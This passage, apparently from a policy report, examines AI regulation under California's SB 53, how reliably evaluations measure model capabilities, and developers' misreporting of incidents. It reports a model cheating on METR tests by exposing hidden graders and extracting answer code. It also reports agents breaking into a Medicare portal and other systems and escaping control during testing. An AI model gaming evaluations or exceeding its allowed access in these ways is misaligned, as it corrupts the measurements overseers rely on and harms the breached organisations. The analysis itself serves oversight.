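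### Two kinds of drift

Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of k each year, a tenfold fall takes

t = ln 10 / ln k years.

At threefold a year this is 2.303/1.099, or 2.1 years. At sixfold it is 2.303/1.792, or 1.3 years.

The rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, so a sixfold yearly fall is slightly faster than the top of the range. The estimate is based on how well language models up to 2023 predicted text, and the rate may be different for dangerous abilities in later models.

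Suppose a certain ability needed exactly 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall | When 10²⁵ operations would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | Late 2029 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | Early 2028 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | Spring 2027 |

After that date, a developer could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation that brings a developer under California's law. The count of operations would still be accurate, but it would have become a worse guide to what the model can do, even though nobody had lied or tried to avoid the law.

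Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. At that rate, two years after a law sets a threshold that just covers the largest model, the largest new model will use 16 times the threshold, and many others will fall between the two. If methods also improve threefold a year, a model as capable as the original will need only a ninth of the computation and fall below the threshold. The law will then cover far more models than lawmakers planned and miss some that are as capable as the one they had in mind.

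Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold ninefold to keep covering models with the same ability, but raise it sixteenfold to keep covering only the largest models. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶.

That makes sense if the main worry is new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest models. It makes less sense if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which would remain dangerous however cheap it became. But a threshold low enough to cover every model with that ability would eventually apply to many small developers, and by then defenders may have had time to prepare. No single number can serve both purposes for long, so Bommasani and colleagues' advice to settle the purpose first matters here.

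### Computing done after training

A model can also become more capable after training if people use more computation to run it. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct program. If the user lets it try 30 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. Thirty attempts use 30 times as much computation as one, but the total used to train the model stays the same.

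*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared how the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary approach treated computation used after training. None of them attached any duty to it. SB 53 likewise defines a frontier model only by the computation used to train it. The summaries of internal use that developers send to the state cover what happens after training, but only developers that have trained a model above the threshold have to submit them.

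Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers at once might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason at length. He doesn't measure this effect. The gain also depends on the task, because repeated attempts help much more when a test can pick out the right answer than when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Developers can also stay under a threshold by building on an existing model, reusing parts of one, or training a small model on the answers of a large one. De Mooy therefore calls computation "a screen, not a definition of risk". She would pair it with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes to a model after training.

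A single compute threshold also doesn't account for differences between kinds of model. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a small specialised model might be dangerous in ways that a much larger chatbot is not. Some language models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is half as many as the smaller model in the earlier example, though the trillion-parameter model might well be more capable.

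These are good arguments against treating a model below the threshold as safe, but weaker ones against having a threshold, since a regulator still needs an easy way to decide which developers to question first.

### "Trust but verify"

The California Report calls its overall approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) examines how to put this approach into practice. The paper starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 tries to get around this by making developers produce the evidence. Because developers know the most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and it gives public bodies some power to check their claims.

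AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view of the three state laws, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

SB 53's weakness is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over developing better AI systems. Officials can't yet see any of these areas well. They have few independent means of testing a developer's claims, they may never hear of an incident that falls outside the law's definition, and they depend on the developer's own summaries to learn what its models do inside the company.

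The last gap matters because most of the other filings come after a model's release. If a company spent six months using an unreleased model to design its successor, the public would have no transparency report on the model in that period, and the state would have perhaps two summaries.

The Carnegie report is partly an insider judgement. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic, and another of the Carnegie report's writers has joined the state office that receives the filings. These ties give them unusual knowledge of the law and some stake in its success, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

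Newsom's advisers took up all three points on 18 November. They recommended that the state set minimum standards for every developer and require independent testing throughout a model's development. They also proposed wider incident reporting and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State standards would require companies to measure some of the same things in the same way. By early December the recommendations were still proposals.

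### Which view of records each rule assumes

The laws combine all four views of how records relate to governing, often within a single Act.

| Instrument | View it mainly assumes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A record need only be good enough to act on | Lawmakers accept some wrong results in return for an early and cheap test |
| EU designation of a model | Records make the facts they state | The Commission's decision gives the model its legal status |
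| Published safety framework | Records make the facts they state, in part | The developer's promise becomes a standard for judging it |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Governing requires an accurate picture | Officials can't respond to an event they have wrong |
| Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 | Governing requires an accurate picture | Officials examine the model as well as the developer's account of it |
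| Illinois's audit, California's verifiers, whistleblower protection | Records drift from what they stand for | Developers have reasons to flatter themselves |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly that records drift | Licensed outsiders would review what developers report |

The frameworks are the hardest to classify. They partly describe what a developer already does, but they also resemble Anscombe's shopping list, because the developer is supposed to make its conduct match them. However, developers write their own frameworks, and a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for 40 named dangers. Developers that want to avoid penalties therefore have a reason to write vaguely, unless the state sets a minimum level of detail.

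The compute threshold has the loosest standard of accuracy, yet it determines which developers have to file everything else. If a developer exaggerates its model's safety in a transparency report, an auditor, an employee or an incident may later expose it. A developer that wrongly puts its training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold, would give California no framework, incident reports or summaries, so officials would have few records that could lead them to doubt the figure.

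## Whether an AI model's capabilities can be measured reliably

In Gujarat, an engineer could show that an audit was false by measuring the same plant's pollution again. Developers' reports to governments are often about what a model can do, such as whether it could help a criminal break into a bank's computers. An auditor can catch a false claim about an ability only if someone can measure that ability, which has proved difficult even for testers with no reason to lie.

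### What a score depends on

A *capability evaluation* is a test meant to show what an AI model can do, including what it could do to cause harm. Testers set the model a series of tasks and usually report how many it completes. The result depends on the model, but also on choices that the testers make:

- The *elicitation* is the prompting, tools and effort they use to draw out the model's best performance.
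- The *harness* is the software around the model. It passes the task to the model, keeps a record of what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions.
- The scoring rule determines what counts as a success.

These choices are all part of h, the measuring rule. Tax law fixes this rule for a VAT return, but AI laws mostly leave it to the developer, so two honest testers can report very different scores for the same model.

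Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it can't. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer once, without cheating, it has the ability. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt, a better tool or another attempt. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.3 per cent of attempts. Testers who try 100 times have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.997¹⁰⁰), while an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

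If a model fails a task n times in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3/n, which is 3 per cent after 100 failures and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. But that limit holds only for the prompts and tools they used. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that the limited access and time outside evaluators usually get make false negatives, or missed dangers, more likely.

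### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score takes account of how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the test's makers ran OpenAI's new model in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models to preserve Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories instead of losing them.

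| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

At low effort, changing the harness raised the same model's score from 17.5 to 98 per cent. Astra also scored higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

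ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. A regulator worried about misuse should therefore give more weight to the higher figure.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9 per cent figure. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW's own reporters, then compared it with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

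OpenAI had already looked into that 7.8 per cent. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

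OpenAI had a commercial reason to find out why a puzzle score was so low. A developer testing for dangerous abilities has the opposite incentive, because a low score makes the model easier to release. With an unsuitable harness, it could report a reassuring score without falsifying anything, and it would have little reason to look for changes like the two settings that tripled the puzzle score.

### How long a task can a model finish?

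METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Length means the time a skilled person would need; the model itself usually takes much less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time.

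METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, T is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If T is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete half of 12-hour tasks, 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 93 per cent of ten-minute tasks.

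A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

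METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capabilities depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

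| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 95 per cent interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats a stolen answer as a solution, although a regulator concerned with hacking might consider the theft itself a worrying ability. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

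METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first figure but not under the other two.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is sensible, but some of the evidence came from the developer, and a trend is least useful when a model departs from it. METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

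### Uncertainty without any cheating

Even when a model does not cheat, its estimated horizon can vary considerably with the choice of tasks. A March analysis by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the full set of about 230 tasks. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15 per cent of the set, lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while the estimates for most other models changed by only 5 to 10 per cent.

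METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. Nearly all of the drop came from one small group of AI research tasks, of a type that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found the successes legitimate as far as it could tell.

The choice of curve also affects the estimate, and can even lower it when performance improves. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve had to slope gently to allow for those failures, so it reached 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without them, the curve could drop more steeply.

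The human times that define the scale are also rough. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts by its human testers fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR replaced its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026).

A regulator could still use time horizons to follow broad progress in software, but not to decide which of two similar models needs a licence, or to judge an ability that the tasks don't cover. When the measure was introduced, the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes on an earlier set of tasks. An increase from that to 12 hours is more than sixfold, which is too large for the choice of curve to explain. But the uncertainty for recent models is often a factor of two in either direction, and in another post METR (2026)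 advises against caring whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent better than the previous best. It also reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight than on software tasks.

Newer models are harder to measure reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The result for Claude Mythos Preview prompted the warning, which appears next to that model's figure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

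*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran into the same limit with a different set of tasks that test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved nearly all of them. A test that a model almost completely passes can show that the model is capable but not how capable, so the estimate of Astra's time horizon ranged from 8 minutes to an hour.

### Test questions with wrong answers

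The tasks themselves may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to repair it, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after engineers screened out flawed problems, and companies widely used it to advertise their models.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 138 problems that one of the company's models had most trouble with. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would have failed.

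The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI picked for being hard, but it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Faults in the test may therefore explain much of the models' apparent remaining weakness.

Other errors pushed scores up. The problems come from public code, so developers can easily train models on the answers accidentally. Every model that OpenAI checked, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some of the problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included information about the required feature from a later version of the software.

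OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the whole set were broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely.

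Some of these faults, such as a misleading description or a test that accepts only one particular solution, make a task harder than it should be. Others make it too easy because the test doesn't check the whole repair. This second kind, or something like it, must matter, because a model that passes 80.3 per cent of tasks fails only 19.7 per cent. If 30 per cent are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were lax or because it had learned or guessed what they required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

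An auditor who repeated either test would have got much the same score as the developer and found nothing wrong. The mistake was in h, where cross-checking can't reveal it. It affected more than advertising, because OpenAI says that such results inform its decisions on safety and on when to release a model. Finding the faults took dozens of engineers' judgements and several rounds of review, though OpenAI notes that AI models now make such checking cheaper.

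### A test score and a real laboratory

Even if a test has no faulty questions and the model answers honestly, a regulator has to know what the score implies outside the test. This matters particularly in biology, where AI models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, and governments want to know whether the models would help an amateur make something dangerous.

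*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

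Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent, and a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it.

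Other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, and the analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

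Hong and colleagues suggest that models that beat experts on written tests helped beginners so little in the lab because beginners, unlike experts, often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. The models frequently gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more didn't do better in the cell task.

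The trial does not settle how dangerous current models are. Developers have released much stronger ones since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real amateur would have to find. The trial does show that officials would be relying on a weak proxy if they judged what a beginner could do with a model by a developer's report, even a truthful one, that the model outscored virologists on a written test.

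### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

Developers have to decide how to handle a model before these questions are settled, and some now base decisions on the uncertainty itself. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of cyberattack capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

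On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions during training and testing, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

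OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, provided better evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In separate expert-led trials, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer the browser was running on. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level.

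This is stronger evidence than a test score, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But waiting for it would have left Astra under the old controls for another 25 days.

As in the example of the chemical tanks, it can be right to act without an accurate measurement. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the harm that a dangerous model would do without them, s the share of that harm they prevent, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. The safeguards are worthwhile if

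p · s · L > C

If C is 1, L is 50 and the safeguards prevent half of the harm, they are worthwhile when p is above 4 per cent, so the developer can decide to use them without knowing whether p is 20 or 70 per cent.

Acting on the warning about Astra had drawbacks, though. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, partly because of the warning and partly because it paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so defenders outside that group had to wait for a tool that might have found flaws in their systems.

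Uncertain measurements can also make it harder to argue for action. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model crossed set levels of ability, and the company hoped that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that this mostly failed. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and found its results ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

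Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the safeguards to its own models anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. It gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, which now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Astra's case was clearer because testers can let a model attack a real browser in an isolated environment, whereas nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

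The best argument for precaution is that it gives developers a reason to test well. A developer that needs safeguards only when tests show a danger can avoid them by testing badly. Under a precautionary rule, it needs them unless tests rule the danger out, so a bad test leaves it paying for safeguards. This works only if someone other than the developer decides when a danger has been ruled out. OpenAI and Anthropic currently decide that for themselves, and a developer in that position could avoid the expense by declaring a weak test good enough.

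## Misreporting by AI developers and what auditors could check

A developer that accepts a weak test may believe the result, or it may have chosen the test because it was weak. Its report to the government will read the same either way. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to find out what the company's staff knew and when, as well as retesting the model.

### Lies, gaps, delays and mistakes

Each way a report can go wrong calls for different evidence.

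| What went wrong | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A developer writes that staff watch every test, but they don't | Staffing and monitoring records for the same dates, and proof that someone responsible knew |
| Omission | It reports three break-ins and leaves out a fourth | An independent search of its logs, an employee, or the victim |
| Late report | It reports a break-in months after finding it | Dated messages showing when staff first knew |
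| Exaggerated claim | It tells investors that software does work people actually do | A count of how much work the software did |
| Honest error | It reports a wrong score because the test was faulty | Notes from the time showing that staff believed the score and had checked it with reasonable care |

SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the outcome of a case can depend on whether the developer was honest.

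Omissions are the hardest misreporting to find, because the report contains nothing to check, but an auditor can still estimate how many there are. Suppose a developer lists 40 incidents. An auditor who searches the logs without seeing the list finds 20, of which 16 are on it. The list seems to contain about 80 per cent of all incidents, so the true total is about 40/0.8, or 50, and the developer left out about 10. This works only if the two searches are independent. If both rely on the same alarms, both will miss the incidents that didn't trigger one, and the estimate will be too low.

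Changing a category can also remove items from a report. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the lists of AI systems that US federal agencies publish. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025. The agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44, and they gave no reason or only a stock sentence for most of them. A developer that decides for itself what counts as an incident could also shorten its reports by changing the definition.

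### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs an unusually well-documented case of late reporting from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November 2026. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia.

In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending for an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into another's Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved some non-public data there, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

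| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which counts against the idea that the company meant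 to hide it.

An auditor could test OpenAI's explanation for the delay by checking whether the email its staff wrote on 10 September contained important facts they hadn't known on 12 August. If it didn't, the explanation would be weak.

Services Australia was slow too. It took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency has also often taken longer than OpenAI's 29 days to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an official audit of 165 breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator. It had reported 117 of them (71 per cent) at least 50 days after learning of them.

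A separate problem is that OpenAI didn't document the break-in until 54 days after it happened. The company found it only by looking back through billions of test and training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has less to report. OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had allowed it to report a later incident to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

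Other developers have disclosed incidents months later. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. Auditors would also need the date of discovery, because a three-month gap could mean that a company was slow to detect the incident or slow to disclose it.

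### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that its testing created a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements to the public. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents.

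No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. California said the figure was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If so, OpenAI told an investigator something it had not told the public. This is a material omission only if the public was entitled to the full figure, or if the company's other statements were misleading without it.

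The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state's claim about false statements depends on what OpenAI knew. If staff saw the signs and the company kept giving the assurance, it was lying. If nobody saw them, the assurance may have been an honest error, though a company that misses such signs for weeks can hardly claim constant oversight. An auditor would want to know which alerts went off, who read them and what they did next.

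OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other companies' problems may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than normal, but they have no bearing on whether its assurances were true.

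### A complaint under SB 53

An earlier accusation concerned SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

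Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

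Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, someone has to establish how independently the model could work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world's rankings for completing tasks independently. An auditor could check whether OpenAI ran the tests it described and whether it settled on its reading before it saw the results, but neither check would show whether the tests were good enough.

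The complaint has had no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the two claims it announced in November were under older laws.

### Different stories for investors and regulators

A developer has reasons to overstate its models' abilities when it talks to investors and to understate their dangers when it talks to regulators. In the first section's notation, d is positive in one report and negative in the other.

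The clearest US cases of exaggeration involve smaller companies. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming the app completed purchases automatically, when workers overseas were placing the orders by hand.

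Investigators could check a claim like Nate's by counting purchases. A frontier developer's claim is usually a test score, which can vary widely without anyone lying. But an auditor can compare what the developer has told different audiences. If a developer tells investors that a model can run a software project alone for a week but tells a regulator that the model can't work independently, the developer has to explain the difference. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as much better at programming while maintaining that it lacked long-range autonomy. Both statements may well be true, because a model can write excellent code in short bursts without being able to work alone for long.

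Developers can sometimes gain from exaggerating a model's dangers, because a warning that it is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a frightening report is honest.

### What the fines can deter

A fine deters a false report only if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million from a false report that lets it release a model sooner. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the developer would profit from one violation even if it were certain to be caught.

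The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. A fine of that size would deter misreporting worth $50 million to the company if the chance of detection were above 8.3 per cent (50/600).

| What the developer pays if caught | Total | Chance of detection needed to deter a gain of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
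| One maximum SB 53 penalty | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| The same penalty, and a court takes back the gain | $51 million | 98 per cent |
| A tenth of the maximum EU fine | $60 million | 83 per cent |
| The maximum EU fine | $600 million | 8.3 per cent |

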